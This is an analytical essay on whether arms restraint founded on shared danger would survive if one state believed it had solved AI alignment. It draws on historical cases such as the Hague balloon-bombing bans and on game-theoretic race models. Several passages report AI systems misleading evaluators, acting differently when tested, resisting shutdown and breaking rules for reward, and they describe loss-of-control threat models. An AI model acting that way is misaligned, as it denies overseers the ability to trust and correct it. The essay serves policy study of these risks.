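# Arms restraint built on shared danger, and what happens when the danger becomes controllable

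## What it means for arms restraint to rest on a shared danger

In 1849 Austrian forces besieging Venice sent paper balloons loaded with explosives towards the city. Some drifted back and exploded over Austrian troops, according to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026).

Arms restraint is any limit that states keep on building, testing or using a weapon, whether by treaty, pledge or habit. States accept such limits partly because some weapons threaten the side that owns them. Poison gas drifts with the wind, an epidemic can cross a front line in either direction, and nuclear fallout lands wherever the weather carries it. Restraint of this kind depends on technical facts that engineers can change. A vaccine or a better delivery system may let an army use the weapon safely, which removes one reason for the limit. The same problem arises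 for artificial intelligence (AI), because much of the case for an international agreement to slow its development rests on the claim that an AI system beyond human control would harm every country, including the one that built it.

### How a weapon can harm its owner

Blowback is harm that a weapon does to the side that uses or keeps it. The Venetian balloons are a case of blowback in use. In the Second World War, Britain released balloons trailing wires to short-circuit German power lines, and one of them cut off the electricity in the English town of Ipswich, according to the Lieber Institute. A weapon can also harm its owner without being used in an attack. Shells leak or explode in storage, and a germ can escape from the laboratory that grows it. A state risks such accidents in possession from the day it builds the weapon. Finally, a weapon may damage something that all sides need, such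 as the air or satellite orbits, and so hurt its owner along with everyone else.

These harms give a state different reasons to care what its rival does. A general whose gas blows back over his own trenches has a reason to stop using it whatever the enemy does, even without a treaty. If the weapon poisons a common environment, he also has a reason to want the enemy to stop, even when the enemy is aiming at someone else. A shared danger, in the strict sense, is harm that falls on the user and its rivals alike, whoever deploys the weapon. Only this kind of harm gives both sides an interest in each other's restraint. An accident with a stored weapon may be contained at the site, but it can become a shared danger if a germ escapes and is contagious enough.

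Two other motives produce limits that look similar on paper. One is deterrence, where a state holds back because it fears its rival's retaliation, even though the weapon itself may work perfectly. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of Hitler, who held back from bombing British cities early in the Second World War because he expected Britain to answer in kind. They also cite James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that compliance depended on reciprocity and that restraint by one side alone was rare. The other motive is humanitarian or moral objection to what a weapon does to its victims, as with bullets that leave glass shards in the body that X-rays cannot detect.

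Most real treaties rest on a mixture of the three motives. Even the short-lived 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons drew on both worry about bystanders and the uselessness of a weapon nobody could aim. This makes the record harder to interpret, because control over a weapon removes only the shared danger. Soldiers with good gas masks may still fear retaliation and find gas repugnant, and either motive may explain why a ban outlasts the danger.

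Lamberth and Scharre explain the demand for arms control by weighing a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which covers cruelty, indiscriminate effects and the power to destabilise politics. They conclude that limits succeed most often with weapons of no great military value. Harm to the weapon's owner does not fit easily into this scheme. It is hardly cruelty, and it mainly lowers military value, since a commander cannot rely on a weapon that may harm his own troops. If it does belong under military value, a technology that removes the harm weakens a limit in two ways, by taking away a reason to keep the limit and by making the weapon more worth having.

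### Real control and believed control

Control here means the ability to use a weapon or technology without suffering the shared danger. A government may have this ability or only believe it does, and it may be alone in this or in the same position as every other side, which gives four combinations.

| | Every side | One side only |
|---|---|---|
| **Real control** | The shared danger has ended. Only deterrence and moral objection still support the limit. | The holder can use the weapon safely and its rivals cannot. The holder has an advantage and one reason fewer to hold back. |
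| **Believed control** | Every side feels free to drop the limit, and all suffer the harm. | One side feels free to drop the limit, and the harm falls on its rivals as well. |

Governments act on the danger they perceive, whatever the danger really is, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) about AI. So a government with a real solution to the danger and one that only believes it has a solution may behave identically until they try to use it, and a rival may be unable to tell which it faces.

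The Venetian balloons show how people can be confident in a weapon they don't fully control. Franz von Uchatius, the artillery officer who proposed them, reported in a letter that two balloons launched from a warship on 15 July 1849 had exploded exactly when he had calculated. He thought it beyond doubt that balloons could deliver bombs at 5,000 fathoms, roughly nine kilometres, "always provided the wind be favourable". He could set a timer by the wind's speed, but the wind could still change direction after launch. *The first air bomb*, a post on the air-war history blog Airminded, reproduces a newspaper's summary of the letter and warns that reliable information about the raids is scarce. Accounts of the number of balloons range from two to two hundred.

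When only one state can control the danger from its weapon, that state may still fear its rival's weapon if it could wreck something both of them need. It then has a reason to leave an agreement but also a reason to want its rival to stay in.

### Why misaligned AI would endanger its builder

Several companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at such work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that superintelligence might follow soon after AGI, because capable AI systems could help design their successors.

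A system like that would serve a state only if it did what the state wanted. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that the party intends, and misaligned if it pursues others. Alignment is difficult because developers train modern AI instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and training can go wrong without anyone noticing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two examples from experiments. In one, AI systems trained with human feedback became better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In the other, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

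With a superintelligence, mistakes of this sort could lead to loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop the system. The system need not be malicious. Rendall and colleagues repeat Stephen Hawking's comparison to somebody building a hydroelectric dam, who may flood an anthill without having anything against ants. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have an incentive to resist correction.

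The usual argument for racing to build superintelligence also implies a danger to the builder. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from that argument, which is that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over every other military power. A system that strong could also overwhelm the state that built it, so a builder that lost control would be as exposed as its rivals. Roussel and colleagues therefore treat an uncontrolled superintelligence as a "public cost", which threatens developer and rival alike. Of the forms of self-harm above, it comes closest to an accident in possession that affects everybody, since the harm could begin before any government had used the system against an enemy. The argument depends on superintelligence being as powerful as the advocates of racing expect. If it turns out weaker, a runaway system would be less dangerous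 and winning the race would be less valuable.

There is still no agreement on how likely any of this is. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 experimental studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and resistance to shutdown, and judged the case "weakly plausible". That is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not of the probability of losing control. The systems studied also date from mid-2025 or earlier. Rendall and colleagues cite newer reports from OpenAI, the evaluation group METR and the UK's AI Security Institute on incidents in 2026, which they say show AI systems knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of reward.

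Aligning an AI always means aligning it to somebody, and this may be the most important fact about alignment for arms restraint. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. If a state aligned a superintelligence with its own aims, it would remove the danger to itself but leave its rivals facing an extremely powerful instrument that works, so the two sides would no longer share the danger.

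The state might also wrongly believe it has succeeded. Advanced AI systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them, so a reassuring result may not show how a system will behave in use. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success with AGI could make governments complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have encouraged states to act as if deterrence will never fail.

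### Prisoner's dilemma and coordination game

Whether a shared danger can restrain rivals depends on what each side gains or loses from each combination of choices, and game theory describes two simple patterns. Suppose that two states must each decide whether to build a superintelligence or refrain. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by building regardless of what the other does, because building brings an advantage if the rival refrains and avoids defeat if the rival builds. So both build, and both end up worse off than if both had refrained. An unenforced promise to refrain is unreliable here, because each side would gain by breaking it.

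In a coordination game, a state does best to refrain from building a weapon if it expects its rival to refrain, and it builds only if it expects the rival to build. Writers on AI often call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Mutual suspicion can still lead the rivals to race, but inspection and reassurance can help prevent that, because neither side wants to cheat a partner that keeps its word.

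Which pattern applies depends on the size of the danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, compare the perceived risk of rushing with the first-mover advantage, which is what a state gains by getting the technology before its rival. States tend to rush when the advantage is larger, and may still rush when the risk is larger, though cooperation then becomes more stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the premise that racing carries substantial risks even for the winner and conclude that the situation is a stag hunt.

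A shared danger is not enough on its own to produce restraint. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, a government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build one if it holds back. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. To change its mind, someone would have to raise its estimate of the first risk or give it grounds to lower the second.

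An AI agreement founded on the danger of misalignment would be an attempt to keep rivals cooperating in a coordination game. It would depend on both sides believing in the danger, and one side could stop believing in it before the other. If one state came to think it had solved alignment for itself, it would see building the AI as safe, and the first-mover advantage would be as large as ever. The central question is whether the agreement would then collapse, or whether something else, such as fear of retaliation or doubt about its own engineers, would still hold that state back.

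### Evidence about an event that has not happened

No AI agreement has yet faced this test, so all the evidence is indirect. Formal models can show what follows from stated assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology that may cause a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and a slower pace is the only stable outcome when it is high. The model assumes that both firms face the same risk and know it. Abraham and colleagues likewise assume that all countries have the same information and perceptions. These assumptions exclude the case at issue, in which one side thinks the danger is over and the other does not.

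Past weapons show how real governments acted when the stakes were high, but the cases are few and the governments' motives are hard to separate. Lamberth and Scharre add that states have repeatedly misjudged how new weapons would develop. Maritime law once required submarines to surface and warn merchant ships before sinking them, and German crews who tried to obey in the First World War were exposed to attack by even lightly armed merchant ships. Analogies from chemical or biological weapons to AI could be wrong for the same reason.

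Experiments can vary the danger while holding everything else constant. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development each round. With no risk, two players who are always unsafe expect a total payoff of 68 each, compared with 59 for two who are always safe. Once the risk of losing everything passes about 13 per cent, the safe pair expects more. But each player runs that risk privately, so the game doesn't represent a shared danger well, and no laboratory experiment can put a country's survival at stake.

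Present conduct shows how seriously people take the risk while they still believe in it. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety work could catch up. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking Washington to back international work on the tools that such a slowdown would need. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Statements like these are easy to make, and a government's conduct before a breakthrough is weak evidence of how it would act afterward.

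The wording of treaties and proposals shows whether their drafters foresaw that the danger might become controllable, and whom they trusted to declare it over. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a call for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues quote its condition for lifting the ban, which is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. One state's private belief that it could develop superintelligence safely would not meet that condition, but that state might decline to wait for everyone else.

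## What formal models predict when one side believes the danger is gone

Whether that state would wait depends on what it expects to lose by waiting. Game theorists have built several models of rivals racing towards a dangerous technology. Most include a parameter for the shared danger, so one can lower it for a single player and work out what the other does, though the modellers have seldom done so.

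This line of work began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first AI, which will be decisive, and a team can go faster by skimping on safety. More teams and greater enmity between them can raise the chance of disaster. Later models keep this tradeoff between speed and safety but differ in what happens to a player who holds back, which can matter more than the size of the danger.

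### A game with two speeds

Abraham and colleagues, at the American research organisation RAND, reduce the race to AGI to a single choice. Two countries each pick, without seeing the other's decision, a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one that spends less on reducing risk. Exactly one of them gets AGI first. Four quantities decide the outcome:

- A is what the first country receives, and B is the smaller amount that the other receives from adopting the technology later.
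- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still gets there first when its rival accelerates. It is less than a half. When both go at the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the shared cost. Both countries pay it if either of them accelerates, even if the cautious one happens to win.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Coming first is worth A − B more than coming second, so the expected gain from accelerating is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the loss is c. If c is larger than the gain, the countries are in a coordination game and mutual restraint is stable, but if c is smaller, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

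Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. The temptation is then 0.2 × 80, or 16, and one country's expected payoffs are these:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to baseline** | 60 | 44 − c |
| **Accelerate** | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If c is 30, a country that accelerates alone expects 46, less than the 60 it gets from mutual restraint, so it has no reason to accelerate alone. If c is 10, it expects 66, and restraint fails. Both countries then accelerate and get 50 each, 10 less than under mutual restraint.

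These figures rest on the assumption that the two countries agree about c. Abraham and colleagues leave differing perceptions for later work, but one can extend their payoffs to that case. If one country's engineers persuade its government that c is only 10, while the other government still thinks it is 30, the first country accelerates. Its rival can see this coming and must choose between a payoff of 14 at the baseline pace and 30 if it accelerates too. One government's change of mind therefore leads both countries to abandon restraint, even though the rival still thinks the technology is as dangerous as before and expects only half of what restraint was giving it.

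Each country ends up with 60 minus the true cost, c. If the confident government's estimate was right, each loses 10. If c is actually 30, each loses 30, and if it is 200, each finishes on −140. This happens whenever the confident government's estimate of c is below 16, even if the true cost is far higher.

The worried country may do better to accelerate even if it is unsure that its rival has changed its mind. On the same numbers, this happens once it puts the chance of its rival accelerating above 1 − 16/c, which is 47 per cent when c is 30. If it feared a loss of 160 instead of 30, it would hold back until that chance reached 90 per cent. A government that is very frightened of the technology will therefore tolerate considerable doubt about its rival before it joins the race.

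Solving alignment also might not push c below the level needed for restraint, because Abraham and colleagues also include in c instability between great powers and the misuse of AGI to make weapons of mass destruction. If misalignment accounts for 20 of the 30, a state that believes it has solved the problem puts c at 10, and restraint ends. If misalignment accounts for only 10, the state still puts c at 20, and restraint holds. But an AGI that reliably serves its owner is presumably worth more to that owner, so A may rise too. With A at 150, the temptation grows to 26, and a c of 20 no longer outweighs it. In the RAND game, the prize and the danger are independent, so it does not capture this effect.

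Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated version of the game, in which AGI could arrive in any round and countries can punish one another. Under one rule, both keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. A country that cheats therefore has a head start for only one round. The full formula includes the profits that countries make from ordinary AI along the way. If those profits are the same at either pace, restraint is stable when c exceeds the temptation multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in that one round. A country that believes c is 10 would then keep to the agreement as long as the chance is below 62.5 per cent (10 divided by 16), while one that believes c is zero would break it however small the chance.

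A moderate drop in fear may do no harm while AGI is distant and rivals notice cheating quickly, but it becomes dangerous near the end of the race. That is also when a state is most likely to think it has solved alignment, because by then it would have systems close to AGI on which to test its methods.

### A race in which waiting changes nothing

In the RAND game, if one country holds back, its rival may hold back too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025; revised May 2026) removes that possibility. It assumes that the race is already under way and that one state will deploy AGI, though which one is uncertain.

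Suppose that AGI is worth V, that deploying it costs I, and that the system turns out to be aligned with probability π. If it is misaligned, a catastrophe costs each state D. In the simplest version the winner takes the whole prize. The state that deploys then expects

πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the state that waits expects

−(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because the state bears it whether it deploys or waits. D therefore cancels out, and the state deploys whenever πV is greater than I. With I at 10 and π at 0.6, any prize above about 17 is enough, whether D is 1,000 or 1 million. The state may deploy even though it knows this is ruinous. With a prize of 100 and D at 1,000, it expects to lose 350 by deploying and 400 by waiting. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". The range widens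 as D grows, because a worse catastrophe raises the prize needed for deployment to bring an expected gain but doesn't change the prize at which states start to deploy.

This seems to contradict the RAND result, in which a large enough danger does restrain both sides. Tan's explanation for the difference is that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice countries make before the race begins, when each can still hope to influence the other.

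Tan also deals directly with one-sided belief. Let π_self be the chance that a state gives its own system of being aligned, and π_rival the chance it gives its rival's. The catastrophe terms no longer cancel, and the advantage of deploying over waiting becomes

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", the value a state puts on preventing a disaster it thinks its rival would cause. With D at 1,000, π_self at 0.99 and π_rival at 0.6, the premium is 390. That is 39 times the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. The danger dropped out of the sum when both sides thought themselves equally competent, but now it gives the state a reason to hurry, and a larger danger is a stronger reason. For this state, a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that many people expect would make governments more cautious, would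 raise D and so speed up the race.

Tan finds the same reasoning in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each of whom has justified competing partly by saying that someone else would do it less safely. These statements are convenient for the people who make them, but the argument holds even if only one side is sincere and neither is right.

### What an agreement does to the cancellation

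Tan's main result depends entirely on the assumption that a state that waits becomes the follower while its rival deploys. An agreement is meant to change that. If it works, a state that waits keeps the status quo, with no prize and no catastrophe. Only deploying then risks catastrophe, so the full danger counts against it.

Tan has a formula for a situation of this kind, though he offers it as a contrast with AI. In a nuclear standoff a state that refrains from attacking survives, so a first strike pays only if the prize exceeds

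(I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If π is instead the chance that alignment works, the same formula gives the prize that would justify breaking an AI agreement which the rival is keeping. Tan does not use it in this way. He does say something close to it about monitoring: if inspections reliably show that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leading state can go back to weighing the danger on its merits.

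With I at 10 and D at 1,000, the two situations compare as follows.

| State's confidence that its AI is aligned (π) | Prize needed if the rival will deploy anyway | Prize needed if the agreement holds the rival back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17 | 683 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 263 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 122 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 20 |

A working agreement gives less protection as confidence grows. At a confidence of 0.6, it multiplies the prize needed for deployment by about 40. At 0.99, it at most doubles that prize.

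This confidence may be wrong. If the prize is worth 100, a state that puts π at 0.99 expects to gain 79 by breaking the agreement. If the true figure is 0.6, breaking it carries an expected loss of 350 for that state and 400 for its rival, which had no say in the decision.

Much depends on the size of D. If a catastrophe would cost 100,000 instead of 1,000, even a state with a confidence of 0.99 would need a prize of about 1,020 to defect. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same relationship with a ratio. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a state is tempted to build alone only when it puts the risk below 10 per cent. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. A government that takes extinction seriously as a possible outcome would therefore need to be very confident of safety before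 it was tempted to defect, though governments may not weigh extinction that way.

Real agreements would fall somewhere between the two columns of the table, because no state could be quite certain of its rival. If r is the chance that the rival breaks out, meaning that it dashes for AGI despite the agreement, the expected cost of waiting is r(1 − π_rival)D. For the state that puts its own system at 0.99 and its rival's at 0.6, that cost is 400r. Deploying costs it 20 before counting any prize, with 10 for the deployment and 10 for the remaining risk. Once r is above 5 per cent, this state prefers to deploy even for a worthless prize. A state that rated both systems at 0.6 would still need a prize of 650 at the same level of doubt. This extension is not in Tan's paper, and its numbers are only illustrative, but it suggests that restraint may fail because the confident state no longer trusts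 its rival enough. That state can tolerate far less uncertainty about cheating than before, because it now regards the rival's AI as the dangerous one.

Tan proposes two remedies for the suicide region, which would affect a state with this belief differently. One is to share the prize. If the follower were sure of half, nobody would gain by going first, whether or not anyone was afraid. But sharing would not remove the saviour premium, because a state that expects its rival to deploy an unsafe system would still want to deploy first, however fairly the prize was divided.

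The other remedy is a bond that a developer posts in advance and forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification, whether or not a disaster follows. A fixed penalty would deter a confident state as much as a nervous one. Tan's text describes the penalty this way, which is a better design than the one in his equation, where the penalty is multiplied by the chance of misalignment and a confident state could therefore discount it. He calculates that the bond would have to equal twice the damage the catastrophe does to each state, and concedes that nobody could post that much. It is also hard to see who could hold a great power's bond and keep it if it were forfeited.

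### Making the technology safer can increase its use

In the cases so far, trouble started when the two sides disagreed about the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, describes a race that grows more dangerous even though the technology has become safer for everyone and everyone knows it. This happens through risk compensation, in which competitors take more risk because the technology has become safer.

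In the model, two states learn about a technology over time, passing through three levels of knowledge. In every period, each state may use the technology or wait. A state that uses it can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hit both states. A state at the top level of knowledge has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. The winner gets 0, each state loses 1 in a disaster, and the loser of the race loses e, which stands for enmity, or how much a state minds being beaten. Because e is always less than 1, a disaster is worse for a state than losing the race.

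In the worked example, Stafford and colleagues set e at 0.3 and place one state a step ahead of the other. They keep the risk of disaster from the weaker, better-understood version at 5 per cent and vary the risk from the powerful one.

When that risk is above about 20 per cent, neither state uses the technology while one of them is behind, and both use the cautious version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still does not use it, but the leader uses its cautious version, and both switch to the powerful version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17 per cent, both use the most powerful version they have at every stage.

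Suppose engineers reduce the risk of each use from 21 per cent to 16. Each use is then about a quarter less dangerous, but neither state has a reason to wait any more, so the overall chance that the race ends in disaster rises. If engineers reduce the risk below 16 per cent, the overall chance falls again, because the states are already taking as much risk as they can. These results describe the safest pattern of behaviour that would be stable at each level of risk. States that failed to coordinate on it could do worse.

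A safety improvement is more likely to do good when enmity is high, because the rivals then have less caution to give up. When Stafford and colleagues raise enmity (e) to 0.6, defeat is worse for the rivals, so they keep using their most powerful versions at levels of risk that would have stopped them at lower enmity. The improvement then reduces the danger of something they were going to do anyway. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore limits its warning that risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of safety work to cases where competitors are *not* deploying the riskiest technologies.

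An AI agreement would try to bring about that condition. Under an agreement founded on shared danger, the parties leave the most powerful systems unused because those systems are dangerous, so a partial solution to alignment could do more harm than no solution. A partial solution also seems likely to come before a complete one. Bitter enemies racing as fast as they can would have more to gain from the same alignment research than wary rivals who have managed to stop.

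The improvement in this example reaches both states at once. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge before its rival is the model's nearest equivalent to one that has a solution the other lacks. That state always deploys immediately and wins. Its control is real, so the disaster never happens, but the rival still suffers defeat. If enmity is high and the laggard's inferior version has a fair chance of working, the laggard gambles on it before the leader reaches the top level, and the leader may hurry in response. A government that announced it was about to solve alignment could set off the same gamble if its rival believed the announcement and expected to suffer as a result.

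### Knowing what the rival can do

In *Racing to the precipice*, the danger rises as the teams learn more about each other's progress. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this result depends on how much luck there is in research.

In the original model, the best performer is certain to win. If both sides know each other's capability, the leader can use its lead to take more precautions. Its chance of deploying without a disaster equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives an even chance of avoiding disaster, and a tie makes disaster certain. Rivals who learn that they are close therefore cut more corners than rivals who learn that they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a weaker competitor sometimes wins, which reduces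 the benefit of cutting corners. In their model, openness about capability is safer than secrecy, except where a slight lead in performance nearly guarantees victory.

Superintelligence might be such a case, if the people who expect it to give a decisive advantage are right. A solution to alignment would also upset the balance between close rivals in this model, where safety always slows development. A state that could be safe without slowing down would pull ahead of an equally capable rival that still had to slow down.

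A mistaken belief can drive a race, as it did after Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out intercontinental missiles "like sausages". Confirmation that they were hopelessly behind ought to have discouraged the Americans, but they couldn't get it. The US Air Force's private estimates put the Soviet Union far ahead, so the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By the time it discovered the error in 1961, it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had four. A false claim to have solved alignment might have the same effect. In the RAND example above, the worried country joins the race once it puts the chance that its rival will accelerate at slightly less than even, and a boast could be enough to persuade it.

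In this model, however, rivals learn only about each other's capability, and nobody is mistaken about safety. Inspectors who could measure a country's computing power exactly might still not notice that its government had stopped fearing the danger.

### Danger as the only source of cooperation

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from the opposite case, a race between the United States and China with no shared danger, and adds complications one at a time. At first, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the stable outcome is mutual sabotage. Powerful new "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make the rivalry worse. Conditions in which the two countries might cooperate appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, including misuse, misalignment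 and the spread of the technology to others.

Repetition helps cooperation in the game of Abraham and colleagues and hurts it in Root's, so its effect evidently depends on what states can do to each other between rounds. In both games, shared danger makes restraint possible, and misalignment is only part of that danger. If a state no longer counted misalignment among the dangers Root lists, misuse and proliferation would remain, and restraint would depend on whether they were large enough to sustain it alone. Misuse by terrorists or criminals might be, since both powers would have reason to fear it even if their own AI were perfectly obedient.

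### What the models leave out

None of these models explains where a state's confidence comes from. They take the cost c and the probability π as given. A real government would hear its engineers argue about the evidence and would notice that foreign engineers were not convinced. Its rival could learn something too, since the confidence of well-informed people is some evidence that they are right. In the RAND example this makes surprisingly little difference, because the worried country accelerates whether or not it is persuaded that c is 10. If it is persuaded, it accelerates because the danger seems small, and otherwise because the confident country has already done so.

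Tan's calculation also assumes that only the first AGI matters, so a state that deploys a safe system ends the danger from everybody else's. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same assumption, and its author acknowledges in a reply to a reader how much the argument depends on it. If a loser's misaligned system could still cause a catastrophe, then at high enough levels of risk each side would want to refrain whatever the other did. Winning would then not make a state safe if it had solved alignment only for itself. It would still need its rival to stop, or would have to give its rival the solution. Neither Tan nor Abraham and colleagues include giving away the solution among the available moves. Stafford and colleagues do discuss sharing safety research, and advise that it may sometimes be better to hold back partial results until they reduce the risk substantially.

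The players in these models are also simpler than real governments. Abraham and colleagues assume that each country directs the companies within it, and none of the models includes a cabinet divided over whether to believe its own laboratory. Such a division could delay a defection, but it could also let a company that believed it had solved alignment go ahead before its government had decided anything.

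The models' largest omission is motives for restraint other than the danger itself. A state that abandons restraint has no moral objection to doing so and no reputation to lose, and it suffers no retaliation except for sabotage and pre-emptive strikes in Root's model and the reversion to racing in the repeated RAND game. With the RAND numbers, a country that believes c is 10 gains 6 by accelerating alone, so these other motives would keep it in the agreement only if it valued them at more than 6. If it believed the danger had gone altogether, it would have to value them at more than 16.

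## Balloon bombing and mines: early rules for weapons nobody could steer

Real cases give messier answers than games do, because governments have other motives that a modeller can leave out. One of the earliest well-documented cases is a ban on bombing from the air. Governments agreed to it in 1899, when balloons drifted with the wind, but most of the great powers refused to renew it in 1907, by which time France and Germany had airships they could steer. Mines also leave their owner's control, but rather than ban them, governments have often allowed them on condition that their makers build in some control.

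### Five years for balloons

Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called the 1899 conference at The Hague. His government wanted to freeze the size of armies and halt improvements in weapons, but it got almost nothing. Holls (1900) recounts in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* that delegates in the military committee rejected limits on gunpowder, high explosives and field guns. They did agree to stop dropping explosives from balloons.

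Captain William Crozier, the American military delegate, argued that balloons were different because their bombs might fall on people who had nothing to do with the war, and harming them would bring the attacker no practical advantage. In a speech that Royse (1928) quotes in *Aerial Bombardment*, Crozier told the delegates that where they had declined to restrict a weapon, they had wanted to protect its effectiveness, even at the risk of more suffering. His case against balloons rested more on harm to bystanders and wasted effort than on danger to the attacker, so the ban only partly resembles an agreement founded on shared danger. But like such an agreement, it depended on a technical fault that engineers might correct.

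Russia's draft proposed a permanent ban, and a sub-committee first adopted it in that form, over the votes of France, Britain and Romania. Crozier objected that the delegates had no experience of the weapon they were about to outlaw for ever. He argued that a steerable balloon might help to decide a battle and would confine the destruction to places that mattered. In the full committee he moved to limit the ban to five years. Colonel Gilinsky of Russia asked for at least ten, then gave way so that the vote would be unanimous.

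The text the delegates adopted, *Declaration (IV,1)* (1899), also limited the ban to wars between its parties. The ban lapsed as soon as an outsider joined the fighting, and any party could withdraw on a year's notice.

Two later scholars disagreed about whether Crozier wanted a permanent ban. The Lieber Institute quotes A. Pearce Higgins, who credited him with a "strenuous attempt" to secure one, and Royse, who thought the Americans were perhaps its most active opponents. Royse has the better evidence. Holls, a member of the American delegation, writes that the committee adopted the five-year limit on Crozier's motion, and that the limit preserved "liberty of action" in case invention progressed. He also reports Crozier's general view that restrictions on military inventions did nothing for peace. Higgins may have confused the sub-committee's first vote with Crozier's position.

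The US Army had already put $50,000 into Samuel Langley's attempt to build an aeroplane that could carry a man, after his steam-driven model flew about three-quarters of a mile in 1896. Royse thinks this work probably explains much of Crozier's insistence on an expiry date, which would suggest that the time limit was the purpose rather than a concession. Russia, by contrast, had rejected one French-built airship as deficient, and another, which the inventor David Schwartz built in St Petersburg, failed while his crew was inflating it. Schwartz then built a second in Germany, which made headway against a strong wind before it crashed. Royse infers that Russia hoped to stop a weapon that it seemed unable to build and that its rivals might soon have.

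That is an inference, since nobody in the debates named a particular airship. Royse goes too far when he finds no humanitarian sentiment in the ban. The Dutch delegate, General den Beer Poortugael, spoke with apparent horror of machines that would drop poisonous gas on troops from the sky. Holls overstates the humanitarian motive when he says the delegates acted "for humanitarian reasons alone", but then explains that balloon bombs were inaccurate and would be of no use to the side that dropped them.

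The five-year ban could be tested only in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, since both countries were parties. Neither bombed the other from the air. But they had only balloons without engines, and a crew that drifted over enemy lines could expect capture, so the two countries would hardly have behaved differently without the ban.

### The vote of 1907

By the time a second conference met at The Hague, the weapon had changed. The French Lebaudy airship had made flights of 60 miles at nearly 25 miles an hour in 1902 and 1903, and French trials in 1905 showed that crews could drop bombs from airships. Belgium proposed to renew the ban for another five years. Britain wanted it to last until the end of a third peace conference, and Britain's version appears in the final text, which the British government printed as *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives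 from Balloons* (1910). Of the 44 states present, 27 signed, but France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan did not.

The positions of five great powers show how closely the vote followed the technology.

| Country | Position in 1899 | Air power by 1907 | Decision in 1907 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **France** | Against a permanent ban | The strongest | Refused |
| **Germany** | Suggested a five-year limit | Strong | Refused |
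| **Russia** | Proposed a permanent ban | Growing quickly | Refused |
| **Britain** | Against a permanent ban | Negligible | Signed |
| **United States** | Moved the five-year limit | Negligible | Signed |

Russia and the United States had reversed positions. Russia, which had wanted to ban aerial bombing permanently, now expected to have airships and would accept only a rule protecting undefended towns. The United States, which had insisted on an expiry date, signed a ban with no fixed end. The US military still had almost no aircraft, although the Wright brothers had flown in 1903.

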